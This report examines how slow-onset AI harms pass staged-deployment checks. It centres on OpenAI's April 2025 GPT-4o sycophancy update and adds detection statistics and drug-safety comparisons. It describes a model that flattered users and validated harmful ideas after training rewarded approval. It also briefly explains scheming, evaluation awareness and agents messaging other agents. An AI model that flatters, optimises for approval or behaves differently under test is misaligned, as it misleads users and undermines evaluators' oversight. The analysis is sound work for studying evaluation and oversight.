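# Slow-onset AI harms that pass every stage check without any deception

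## Stage checks and the harms they can miss

Companies that build frontier AI systems, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, usually release a new model in stages, to growing numbers of users or for more demanding uses. This is called staged deployment. Before each move to wider or riskier use, the system must pass a test or review called a stage check. The companies hope to find faults while few people can be harmed by them. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, add that a gradual release gives the provider time to watch for problems while it can still update or shut down every running copy.

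Stage checks work well for faults that are common, quick and visible, but less well for slow-onset harm, which becomes detectable only after long use, at large scale or through accumulation. Such harm can pass every check even when the system hides nothing.

This section needs a fairly wide definition of harm that includes social developments, because much slow-onset harm has no date and no single victim. Gipiškis and colleagues define harm as a negative event or negative social development that causes damage or loss to people, property or the environment, and risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025), a study of AI incident reports, mentions the effects of overreliance on AI in education and of AI companions on human relationships, but excludes both from its analysis because they rarely show up as individual incidents.

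### How a model reaches its users

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is one of the plainer public accounts of how a company checks a model before release. OpenAI wrote it after withdrawing a GPT-4o update that had passed the checks and then flattered users. The company runs offline evaluations, which are tests on prepared prompts without real users, for mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. Its own experts also spend time talking with the model to get a feel for it. In 2025, the safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user, and the company used tests for problems such as hallucination more to track progress than to stop a release. If the model still looks like an improvement, the company runs an A/B test, in which it gives the new version to a small random share of users and compares them with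 the rest on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, follows much the same process. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), its engineers rely on benchmarks, safety evaluations, performance metrics and spot checks, and release changes to small "canary" groups first.

Some safety evaluations have a threshold, which the developer sets in its safety framework, the published rules for how it tests models and what must follow from the results. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025, and notes that there is no established way to validate a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. OpenAI's framework rates a model "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can, without human help,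 find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real-world systems and build working exploits for them, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a protected target given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company's GPT-6 Astra model meets this threshold. OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release, strengthened the safeguards, and planned to give a small group of testers the advanced cybersecurity functions first. The general release was also staged. Some cybersecurity customers got access first and other paying customers were to follow, according to Gulf News' *New GPT-6 Astra model promises powerful automation with tighter safeguards*.

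Stage checks have advanced since 2025. For the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document that accompanied the launch, OpenAI simulated the model's work on more than 54,000 internal tasks for Codex, its coding agent, and counted signs of misaligned behaviour. Astra received about half as many higher-severity flags as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI treats this mainly as evidence about internal use, since outside use differs. The card also covers simulated long conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, in which a simulated user reacts to what the model writes. These tests come closer to checking for slow-onset harm than anything on the 2025 list. But the score is the share of the model's messages that comply with policy, and a long run of compliant messages could still leave a person worse off.

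After release, the company monitors the model. For Astra, OpenAI added classifiers that inspect the model's reasoning and actions for unauthorised behaviour and can stop a task. These classifiers target the model's behaviour rather than harm that builds up in users. One tool for monitoring that harm is aggregate usage analysis, which measures patterns across very many interactions, usually without anyone reading individual ones. If something looks wrong, the remaining step is rollback, which means replacing the released version with an earlier one.

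| Step | Question | People | Length of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluation | Does the model respond acceptably to prepared prompts? | No users | One reply, or one simulated conversation |
| Expert testing | Does anything seem wrong to an experienced person? | Company experts; outside testers for some models | Sessions before launch |
| Safety evaluation with a threshold | Can the model do something that calls for stronger safeguards? | No ordinary users | Before launch; may delay it by weeks |
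| Deployment simulation | How would the model behave on realistic work? | No new users; over 54,000 tasks for Astra | The length of a task |
| A/B test | Do users rate and use the new version at least as well as the old? | "A small number" at OpenAI, which gives no figure | OpenAI gives none |
| Gradual rollout and monitoring | Does anything visible go wrong as use grows? | From selected customers to all users | Two days of rollout and two of close watching for the GPT-4o update |
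| Rollback | Can the company restore the earlier version safely? | All users of the new version | About 24 hours for the GPT-4o update |

As a new version reaches more people, the company has less experimental control. Before launch, it can compare versions carefully, but with few or no users. After a full rollout, it has many users but no comparison group, unless it keeps some of them on the old version.

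A reviewer cannot estimate how many users are affected by multiplying a test score by the number of users. Most safety scores do not measure prevalence, which is the share of users or conversations in which something occurs. OpenAI builds many of its evaluations from cases that earlier models handled badly, and cautions that the error rates do not represent average traffic. These tests can show whether a new model handles known hard cases better, but not how often those cases arise in a population.

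### Passing a check without deception

Much writing on AI safety deals with systems that pass tests by deceiving their testers. In this kind of deception, also called scheming, an AI system deliberately behaves well under test in order to pursue other aims later. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release.

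Slow-onset harm does not require deception. The system responds to the same situation in the same way in test and in use, but it still passes the check because the test involved fewer people, less time or simpler surroundings, or used an unsuitable standard of comparison. The two cases differ in what would have happened if the testers had disguised the test perfectly. A deceptive system would have behaved differently and might have failed, while a system that causes slow-onset harm would still have passed.

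A model may recognise a test and act more carefully during it without any further aim. This evaluation awareness breaks the assumption that a model behaves the same whether or not it is being tested, though it is not scheming. OpenAI lists it among the limits on what its Astra results establish. Reviewers have to deal with it separately, because removing it would not reduce any slow-onset harm.

Anthropic's 2025 postmortem describes unusually clearly how a fault passed the company's checks without any deception. On August 5, a routing error began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong type of server, affecting about 0.8% of that model's requests. The company's evaluations did not detect the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, and the early complaints looked like normal variation in feedback. On August 29, a routine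 change to load balancing misrouted far more requests, and in the worst hour, on August 31, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Some users were affected much more than the average suggests, because a user whose request had gone to a wrong server was likely to be sent back to the same one. The fault degraded answers but caused no catastrophe, and a software fault is easier to repair than a change in people. Even so, the case is a very good illustration of how a small sample and a noisy measure can let a problem go undetected.

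In spring 2026, three unrelated product changes lowered the quality of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Each change affected a different group of users on its own schedule. Users complained for six weeks, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Anthropic wrote that at first neither its internal use nor its evaluations reproduced the problems.

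A system can also do exactly what its makers intended and still cause harm because of where people use it. Hoffmann calls this integration harm. Chicago's police began to use ShotSpotter, which detects gunfire from sound, in 2016. A 2024 evaluation linked it to about 70 dispatches a day, twice the earlier level, and found that officers then reached emergency callers later and made fewer arrests. Even a very large test of how accurately the device recognises gunshots would not have revealed this, because the harm fell on callers who had nothing to do with the device.

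### The ways a harm gets through

There are at least six, and more than one can be at work in the same release.

- The harm is too rare for the sample. Something that one user in 100,000 suffers would most likely not occur even once in a test with 10,000 people, yet it would reach about 7,000 of the 700 million people who, by the count of Bengio and colleagues, use leading AI systems every week.
- The harm appears after the test has ended. The time between first exposure to a system and the appearance of harm is its latency: a pupil who leans on an assistant from September may do badly in an exam in June, long after a two-week trial has closed with satisfied users.
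- The release itself changes people or data. This is a performative effect, a change that comes from deploying the very model that was meant to predict or serve those people: in an audit that Hoffmann cites, Amazon customers who had interacted with products that misinform about vaccines were more likely to meet misinformation in their recommendations.
- The harm arises only among several systems. In internal testing OpenAI noticed agents communicating with other agents of the same user, and none of the agent-to-agent measurements in the Astra card capture how readily they do so, harmful or not.
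- The comparison has moved. The baseline is the state of affairs with which a company compares a new release, and if each of ten updates may be 1% worse than the one before, all ten pass and the last stands nearly 10% below the starting point.
- The limit has loosened. A team that lets one urgent release through at 1.2% against a limit of 1%, and sees no disaster, may treat 1.2% as ordinary the next time; normalization of deviance is the name for this process, in which repeated breaches of a standard without disaster come to count as normal.

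These problems need different fixes. Testing with more users or for more weeks will reveal harms that are rare or late. A larger test helps much less with harms that come from a release's effect on a whole population or from agents interacting with each other, because a small group of users with one system does not reproduce those conditions. If the point of comparison has moved or a limit has been loosened, a harm can pass even when it is measured exactly, because the standard it is judged against has changed.

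The moving comparison is harder to spot when it takes a respectable form. Bengio and colleagues observe that some companies state their tolerance in terms of marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to a stated baseline, such as existing models and other technologies. This is a sensible way to judge one release, but a poor measure of the total risk after twenty.

All six also assume that somebody has thought of the harm and written a test for it, but often nobody has. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, judge that the frameworks for anticipating misuse are immature and find that most organisations do not list misuse scenarios systematically. Gradual effects on ordinary users are probably harder to foresee than misuse, because misuse has a culprit whom a tester can imagine.

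By the time anyone sees the harm, withdrawing the system may do too much damage, because people have arranged their work around it and rely on it for advice. Gipiškis and colleagues point out that a developer cannot decommission a model whose weights (the numerical parameters that make the model run) are public, because the developer no longer controls the copies.

### Three strategies for correcting a mistake

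Developers and safety researchers look to three broad strategies for putting a mistake right after it has happened.

Corrigibility is an AI system's readiness to let people correct it or shut it down. Once people have decided that something needs correcting, a corrigible system does not resist.

Staged scaling means raising a system's capability, autonomy or reach one step at a time, with a check before each step. It relies on problems appearing in a mild form at one step before they become serious at the next.

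Reversible deployment means releasing a system so that rolling it back or shutting it down stays possible and practical. It helps only if someone has grounds to withdraw the system while doing so is still easy.

Each strategy therefore depends on somebody noticing harm in time. A company might have a fully corrigible system, a careful sequence of stages and a working rollback procedure, yet correct nothing because every check passed. Bengio and colleagues describe defence-in-depth as layers of independent safeguards, so that one can prevent harm if another fails, and they add that it may be less effective against systemic risks than against accidents and misuse. If the strategies all depend on the same signal, they are not independent, and missing that signal can produce a common-mode failure, in which several safeguards fail at once from one shared cause.

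## A release that passed its checks: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with users far too readily. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) mentions a user who asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. ChatGPT replied that it had potential. OpenAI's first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put the number of people using ChatGPT each week at about 500 million.

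OpenAI's fuller account, published on May 2, covers each check. Hill and Valentino-DeVries interviewed more than 40 current and former employees for the *New York Times*, and their article adds detail that OpenAI left out, though much of it comes from people who spoke anonymously.

### How several improvements added up to a fault

OpenAI turns a base model into an assistant in two steps. It first trains the model on examples of ideal responses. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, OpenAI scores them with several reward signals, and training makes responses like the high-scoring ones more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the response, and their relative weights shape how the finished model behaves.

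The April update combined changes involving user feedback, memory and fresher data, among others. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

OpenAI has not published the weights, but an example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a frank reply scores 5 points above a flattering one on the existing signals, and each of three changes moves the gap 2 points towards flattery. Any one change alone leaves the frank reply 3 points ahead, but all three together put the flattering reply 1 point ahead, so training then favours flattery.

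OpenAI called this an early assessment. It was less sure about memory, which seemed to make sycophancy worse in some cases but not generally. The ratings are the most likely cause, since the teams that investigated the update concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, was surprised that OpenAI had apparently not used the ratings in this way before, though it had collected them for a couple of years.

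OpenAI tested both the individual changes and the combined model before launch, but it had no measure of the behavior that the combination had changed.

### What each check found

Engineers made many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored best on intelligence and safety evaluations. Results from the offline evaluations, including those of behaviour, generally looked good. None of the evaluations in the launch process tracked sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance, but had not yet made that research part of the launch process.

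OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. A researcher had described the risk in 2021, and Anthropic had built an evaluation for it in 2022. OpenAI knew about the harm but had no measurement of it when it decided whether to launch.

One version, which staff came to call HH, stood out in the A/B test. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its responses and were more likely to return to it daily. Neither account suggests that the model behaved differently during testing. People in the test received the same flattery that everyone else received a little later, and on average they liked it.

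OpenAI concedes that its A/B tests lacked the signals to detect sycophancy in enough detail. An arguably deeper problem, which the company does not spell out, is that it trained the model partly on thumbs-up ratings and then used thumbs-up ratings to help judge the result. If a model learns that flattery earns approval, a test that counts approval will score the flattery as an improvement. A larger test would not have helped, and would probably have made the company more confident in the wrong answer.

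The expert testers came closest to finding the fault, with some saying that the model felt slightly off. The two accounts differ on how specific the concerns were. OpenAI writes that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing, and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. According to three employees, however, the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the employees are right, people inside the company had identified the fault before launch, and the failure lay more in the decision to launch than in the testing.

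OpenAI then had to choose between good metrics and a subjective warning. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and a week later said the launch was the wrong decision. Commercial priorities probably played some part too, since by April 2025 the rate at which people returned to ChatGPT had become an important measure of success.

Willison considers OpenAI's decision to trust the numbers over the testers the biggest mistake of the episode. That seems right, although it is easier to see in hindsight. Experienced testers often have vague misgivings, and a company that cancelled a release over every one would release very little. But OpenAI lacked a rule for how to respond to them. It could, for example, have delayed the launch for a few days, tested the old and new versions on a set of plainly bad ideas, and counted how many endorsements each produced.

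### From release to rollback

| Date in 2025 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| March 27 | Released the previous GPT-4o update, which staff called GG |
| April 24–25 | Rolled out HH |
| April 26–27 | Watched early usage and feedback, and concluded by Sunday, April 27, that the model was not behaving as intended |
| Late on April 27 | Changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to reduce the flattery quickly |
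| April 28 | Began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours |
| April 29 | Recorded the reversal in its release notes |
| May 2 | Published its detailed account |

By the standards of software maintenance this was quick. Vocal users complained almost immediately, and the company restored the earlier version within days.

It is less obvious why the public objected so soon to a model that the A/B testers had liked. OpenAI says it relied too much on short-term feedback and did not fully account for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. People may like a certain kind of reply at first but find it annoying after seeing it many times. The average may also have hidden a large minority who disliked the update. If, for example, 55% of testers prefer a new version and 45% dislike it, the new version wins, but 45% of 500 million users is 225 million people, and some of them will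 complain publicly. Both explanations may be true, and OpenAI has not published the data needed to distinguish them.

The rollback removed HH but restored GG, which was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote at the time that the last couple of updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was among them. OpenAI kept GG because going back further would have meant losing gains in mathematics, science and coding.

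In March, before HH existed, Altman and other leaders had already received puzzling emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. OpenAI did not see how common such conversations were, because its investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, and not yet for signs of psychological distress.

The *New York Times* found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. These cases cannot show the effect of the April update, which was in full use for only a few days, or how many of the crises ChatGPT caused, since there is no comparison group. But they do suggest that the bad version OpenAI spotted and withdrew, though the best-known part of the episode, was the smaller part of the problem.

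### Whether OpenAI kept its promises

In its May account, OpenAI promised to treat behaviour and personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and the A/B test looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy evaluations to the launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its offline and A/B tests, and in some cases let volunteers try a version before launch in an "alpha" phase. It committed to announcing even subtle updates and explaining their known limitations.

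Of OpenAI's promises, the one to measure sycophancy has the best evidence of being kept. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) gives the latest GPT-4o a sycophancy score of 0.145 in offline tests, where lower is better, and the main GPT-5 model 0.052. Early A/B tests also measured sycophancy, which the April test had missed, and found that its prevalence in a random sample of replies fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

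One reservation is that OpenAI also used a sycophancy score as a reward signal in training GPT-5, so the model may have learned in part to satisfy the scorer, much as HH learned to please the people who pressed thumbs-up. Outside research offers some reassurance. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* reports that researchers from City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o, and that the nonprofit laboratory Transluce found the later GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce potentially delusional beliefs.

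Tests for emotional reliance and for signs of psychosis or mania took longer. When OpenAI had built them, it ran them retrospectively on the default model it had launched in August 2025. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that this model scored 0.507 on emotional reliance and 0.273 on mental health, where 1 means that no reply broke policy. The October 3 version scored 0.976 and 0.926. The test cases were deliberately hard and did not represent average traffic, but the August scores still show that, more than three months after the sycophancy episode, OpenAI launched a default model with serious weaknesses that its checks could not yet measure. OpenAI made both evaluations part of its standard pre-release review with GPT-5.1 in November.

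OpenAI's communication about later updates has been mixed. Its *Model Release Notes* announce several changes of tone, including a more conversational default personality for GPT-5.2 Instant in January 2026, but mostly don't list known limitations. On January 10, 2026, the company shortened the thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking, and by mistake also shortened the setting for users who had asked for longer reasoning. The notes describe this in an entry dated February 4, the day OpenAI restored the setting. By August 2026, however, OpenAI was publishing safety evaluations, including ones for mental health, with an incremental update to GPT-5.6.

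The promise to block launches is the hardest to verify from outside, because a launch that a company stops privately may leave no public record. The release notes up to August 2026 do not mention an alpha phase, but they do show that in June 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update to o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, less than a week after releasing it, because automated monitoring had detected more flagged content. The rollback is good evidence that OpenAI will reverse a release when a metric looks bad, but little evidence of what it will do when the metrics look good and the testers are uneasy.

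The commercial pressure also continued. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the new, safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily active users by the end of the year.

### A tenth as strong, ten times over

HH's sycophancy was conspicuous, so the case is only indirect evidence about slow-onset harm. A closer example would be if OpenAI had reached the same level of sycophancy through ten updates, each with a tenth of the shift.

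All ten updates would very likely have passed the checks of April 2025. The offline evaluations would have missed the change as before, and each A/B test would have been neutral or slightly favourable. The testers found the full shift only slightly off, so they would probably have noticed nothing in the smaller steps. By the sixth or seventh update, they would have been comparing the model with one that was already quite flattering.

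The newer evaluations would help, but they could still miss a gradual decline. The gap between GPT-4o and the main GPT-5 model on the offline sycophancy test is 0.093. If a decline of that size were spread evenly over ten updates, each would change the score by about 0.009, which could easily disappear in the noise. In the May 2026 system card for GPT-5.5 Instant, OpenAI describes the model's declines from GPT-5.3 Instant on the emotional reliance test as not statistically significant. One such result is no cause for alarm, but ten in a row would be. If each update were equally likely to score better or worse by chance, all ten would score worse only about once in a thousand times. A reviewer would notice the pattern only by looking at the whole series.

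Users would also have been a weaker safeguard against a gradual change, because they would not have had the contrast they saw in April between Wednesday's ChatGPT and Friday's. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* describes later disagreement among users over whether the sycophancy had gone or had only become harder to detect. Its writer told ChatGPT in one conversation that social media had made people happier, and in another that it had made them lonelier. The replies began "I agree with part of that" and "Broadly, yes". The test was tiny and informal, but it gives an idea of what a faint shift looks like, since neither reply would prompt a complaint.

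Total exposure could be far larger. GPT-4o received five major updates in roughly its first year, so ten would take about two years. If each stayed in use for 73 days, users would receive the equivalent of about 400 days of full-strength sycophancy, compared with four or five days of HH. This comparison assumes that harm is proportional to sycophancy. If mild sycophancy harms almost nobody, the difference would be much smaller.

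The scenario also requires the ten shifts to point in the same direction. Random shifts would largely cancel, typically leaving about a third of the full effect. The shifts would plausibly not be random, because a company that trains on user approval and selects versions by approval and return visits pushes the same way each time.

Withdrawal would also be much harder. Rolling back the tenth update would leave nine-tenths of the shift in place, and removing the whole shift would mean giving up two years of other improvements. OpenAI faced a smaller version of this choice in April 2025, when it had only one earlier update to consider removing, and it kept that update, GG.

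## Working out what a check can detect

A test can miss a rare harm if it has few users, or a slight decline if its scores are noisy. The chance of missing a harm depends on the number of users, how often the harm occurs, how long it takes to appear and whether people also suffer it without the system. A tester can calculate this chance before the test begins.

### Harms that only the system causes

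Suppose that a harm strikes a share p of users during a test and that n users take part. Each user escapes with probability 1 − p. If users do not affect one another, all of them escape with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one case is

1 − (1 − p)^n

If a harm affects 1 user in 10,000, a test with 5,000 users has about a 61% chance of including no cases (0.9999^5,000 ≈ 0.61) and a 39% chance of including at least one. This assumes that the tester recognises every case. If a classifier or a human reviewer misses half of all cases, the chance of finding at least one falls to about 22%.

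If none of the n people in a test suffers the harm, the test rules out high rates of it. By convention, testers rule out any rate that would have produced such a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest remaining rate, p, satisfies (1 − p)^n = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three.

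For a clean test of 5,000 users, the limit is 0.06%. In September 2026, OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users at 1.2 billion, and 0.06% of that is 720,000 people. The true number is at most 720,000 and may be zero, and the test can't distinguish between the two.

| Users in the test | Chance of a case at 1 in 1,000 | At 1 in 10,000 | At 1 in 100,000 | Highest rate left open by a clean test | That rate among 1.2 billion users |
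|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 99% | 39% | 5% | 0.06% | 720,000 |
| 50,000 | Over 99.9% | 99% | 39% | 0.006% | 72,000 |
| 500,000 | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% | 99% | 0.0006% | 7,200 |

These figures are fairly encouraging for staged deployment. A harm that would probably not show up among 5,000 users is almost certain to occur once 50,000 have the new version. But the larger rollout helps only if someone is still monitoring it, and OpenAI closely monitored the GPT-4o update for about two days.

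### Harms that people already suffer

One case of an entirely new harm is enough to start an investigation. But people have mental health crises, fail exams and lose money with or without a chatbot, so one such case among users of a new version proves very little. The tester has to compare how often these harms occur in two groups and check whether the difference is larger than chance would explain.

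Suppose 0.15% of people using the old version have a crisis during the test, and the new version raises this to 0.18%. The tester accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when the versions are equally safe, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. Statisticians call this chance the power of the test. The tester can calculate how many people each group needs in five steps.

1. A share p measured in n people varies by chance, with a variance of p(1 − p)/n. For the old version, p(1 − p) is 0.0015 × 0.9985 = 0.001498. For the new one it is 0.0018 × 0.9982 = 0.001797.
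2. The variance of the difference between the groups is the sum of the two, 0.003295/n. Its square root is the standard error, a measure of how far the difference typically strays by chance.
3. At the 5% level, the tester reports a difference only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors in either direction. Chance alone produces a difference that large 5% of the time.
4. For 80% power, the true difference must be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that line, because a normally distributed result lands above a point 0.84 standard errors below its centre 80% of the time. The total is 2.80.
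5. The true difference is 0.0003, so 0.0003 = 2.80 × √(0.003295/n). Solving for n gives 2.80² × 0.003295 / 0.0003², or about 287,000.

The tester therefore needs about 287,000 people in each group, or 574,000 in all. With 5,000 in each, the tester would expect seven or eight cases in one group and nine in the other. The test would have about a 7% chance of finding a significant difference, barely above the false-alarm rate. The rate of harm would have to triple before that chance reached 80%. Yet a rise from 0.15% to 0.18% among 1.2 billion users would mean 360,000 more people in crisis.

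A report of "no significant difference" means little unless it also gives the range of differences consistent with the data. If about 0.15% of users in each group of 5,000 had a crisis, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would extend about 0.15 percentage points in either direction, so the new version could have doubled the rate.

Detecting a rise half as large, to 0.165%, takes about 1.1 million people in each group. Tracking many outcomes also requires larger groups. A tester who checks 20 outcomes at the 5% level should expect one false alarm on average from a harmless release. Dividing the 5% among the 20 outcomes corrects for this, but raises the group size in the original example to about 547,000. Because most users are still on the old version, the company can make the comparison group very large. For a single outcome in the original example, only about 157,000 people then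 need to receive the new version.

### Harms that begin after the test ends

All these calculations use the rate during the test. If only a share F of the eventual cases appear before the test ends, the tester has to replace p with p × F.

Suppose that a harm eventually affects 1 user in 1,000. A test that followed 5,000 users for long enough would have about a 99% chance of finding at least one case. If only 1% of cases appear within the first two weeks, the rate during a two-week test is 1 in 100,000, and the chance of finding a case among 5,000 users falls to about 5%. If no cases appear that early, the test can't detect the harm, however many users it includes.

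A tester cannot always make up for a shorter test by adding users. A test with 130,000 users for two weeks and a test with 5,000 users for a year both amount to 5,000 user-years. If a harm is equally likely to occur on any day of use, the two tests are about equally good at finding it. But if the harm takes six months of use to develop, the two-week test will miss it.

Before a test starts, a reviewer can ask for a written statement of what it can detect and over what period, such as "With 5,000 users over 14 days, this test has an 80% chance of producing at least one case of a harm that affects 1 user in 3,100 within 14 days." The final "within 14 days" is easy to leave out, but without it the claim would be false for any harm that takes much longer to appear.

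### The record of new medicines

Medicines also go through stages, from small trials to larger ones and then to general sale, and researchers have counted how often safety problems emerge after approval. *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics* (Downing, Shah and colleagues, 2017) followed all 222 new drugs that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved from 2001 to 2010. Over a median follow-up of 11.7 years, 71 of them (32%) had at least one safety event, meaning a withdrawal for safety reasons, a new boxed warning (the most prominent kind on a label) or an FDA safety communication. The median time from approval to the first event was 4.2 years.

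Only three of the 123 events were withdrawals, so those numbers do not mean that a third of the drugs were too dangerous to sell. The 4.2-year figure is also not strictly a latency, because it includes the time doctors took to report cases and the agency took to act.

A newer and larger count gives a somewhat lower share. In *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues (2026) found that the FDA had taken safety actions on 130 of 560 drugs (23.2%) approved from 2001 to 2019. After a 2007 law strengthened surveillance of approved drugs, the median time to a first action fell from 3.1 to 1.8 years among drugs with an action in their first five years. Over the whole follow-up, however, the change in timing was not statistically significant, so the evidence that closer surveillance finds problems sooner is mixed.

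It can also take years to remove a problem after finding it. In *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, withdrawn medicines launched after 1960 had a median of 4 years from launch to the first report of a harmful reaction and 10 years from launch to the first withdrawal.

### Rofecoxib: late harm or late detection?

Merck sold the painkiller rofecoxib as Vioxx from 1999 to 2004. Its harm probably began early and took a long time to detect, though people often cite it as a drug whose harm took a long time to develop.

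*Selective COX-2 Inhibitors* describes an early trial of 8,076 patients in which those taking rofecoxib had more heart attacks than those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether rofecoxib caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. The researchers suggested that naproxen was protective.

*Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial* (Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, 2005) provided the decisive evidence, from a trial of whether rofecoxib prevented growths in the bowel. For up to three years, 1,287 patients received the drug and 1,299 received a placebo. Heart attacks, strokes and other events caused by blood clots occurred in 46 patients on the drug and 26 on the placebo, a relative risk of 1.92. According to the paper, the extra risk became apparent only after 18 months.

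Physician's First Watch (2006) reported that the *New England Journal of Medicine* had corrected the paper, and that the journal's statistical consultant did not think the data showed that a shorter course was safe. Merck stood by the 18-month claim. *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (Baron, Sandler and colleagues, 2008), the trial's final analysis, found that the relative risk had not changed substantially over time and that the data were compatible with an early rise.

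The formulas help explain how the mistake could happen. At the placebo group's overall rate, 1,300 patients would have about 15 events in 18 months, or about 29 if they took a drug that nearly doubled the risk. A trial of that size would find a significant difference only a little more than half the time, so similar event rates in the first 18 months were weak evidence of safety.

Other studies disagree about how early the risk began, but none supports a delay of 18 months. In *Cardiovascular Risk with Non-Steroidal Anti-Inflammatory Drugs*, a review of observational studies, five of the seven rofecoxib studies with data on new users found a raised risk within 30 days. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026) found a raised risk only after more than three months of continuous use.

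Moslemzadeh and colleagues also asked how soon the harm could have been detected in British medical records. They compared each patient's use of rofecoxib just before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with the same patient's use in earlier periods. This method detected a signal two years after the drug reached the British market, more than three years before its withdrawal. A more conventional comparison with other patients took three years. These results are a best case, because the researchers knew which harm to look for and the regulators of 1999 did not. Doctors have little reason to suspect a painkiller when a 74-year-old has a heart attack, and the researchers add that doctors' voluntary reports are poor at detecting harms that are common even without the drug.

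### Where the comparison with AI fails

An AI company is much better placed than a drug company to detect rare harms. Merck's trial needed 108 centres in 29 countries to enrol 2,586 patients. A company with 1.2 billion weekly users could assign 574,000 people to a test, which is less than 0.05% of its users. Latency and measurement, however, are harder problems for AI.

The patients in the rofecoxib trial took the same 25 mg tablet throughout, but a year-long test of a chatbot updated as often as GPT-4o would mix several versions, and the first would be long out of date by the end. Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026) raise this problem in *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence* and add that a chatbot adapts to each person, so two people who use it every day do not receive the same treatment. They also find that most existing experiments cover a single task over a short period, which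 they compare to studying diet by measuring one meal.

The outcomes are also less clear. Even for heart attacks and strokes, the trial's doctors reported serious events in 121 patients, but an independent committee that did not know who had taken the drug confirmed only 72. No comparable procedure exists for deciding whether someone has become too dependent on a chatbot or lost a skill. If a teenager becomes depressed after months of heavy use, the chatbot may have contributed, or the teenager may have turned to it because of early symptoms. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) lists this difficulty of attribution among the main limits of its own monitoring proposals.

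Outside researchers also lack drug regulators' power to require reports. Parikh and colleagues point out that AI companies control the data these researchers would need to study the companies' products.

The drug figures are therefore poor predictors of how many AI releases will have problems. But they show that a field with long trials, defined outcomes and legal reporting duties still finds many problems years after approval. Two-week chatbot tests are unlikely to do better at detecting slow-onset harm.

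### What a tester can change, and the cost

**A larger sample** makes a rare harm easier to detect but exposes more people to it. For a harm that affects 1 in 10,000 users, a sample of about 30,000 gives a 95% chance of at least one case, and three users would suffer the harm on average. That average is about the same for any rate p, because the required sample is always about 3/p. In the comparison of 0.15% with 0.18%, the group on the new version would have about 86 extra crises. That many cases may be acceptable for a minor harm but would be very hard to justify for suicide.

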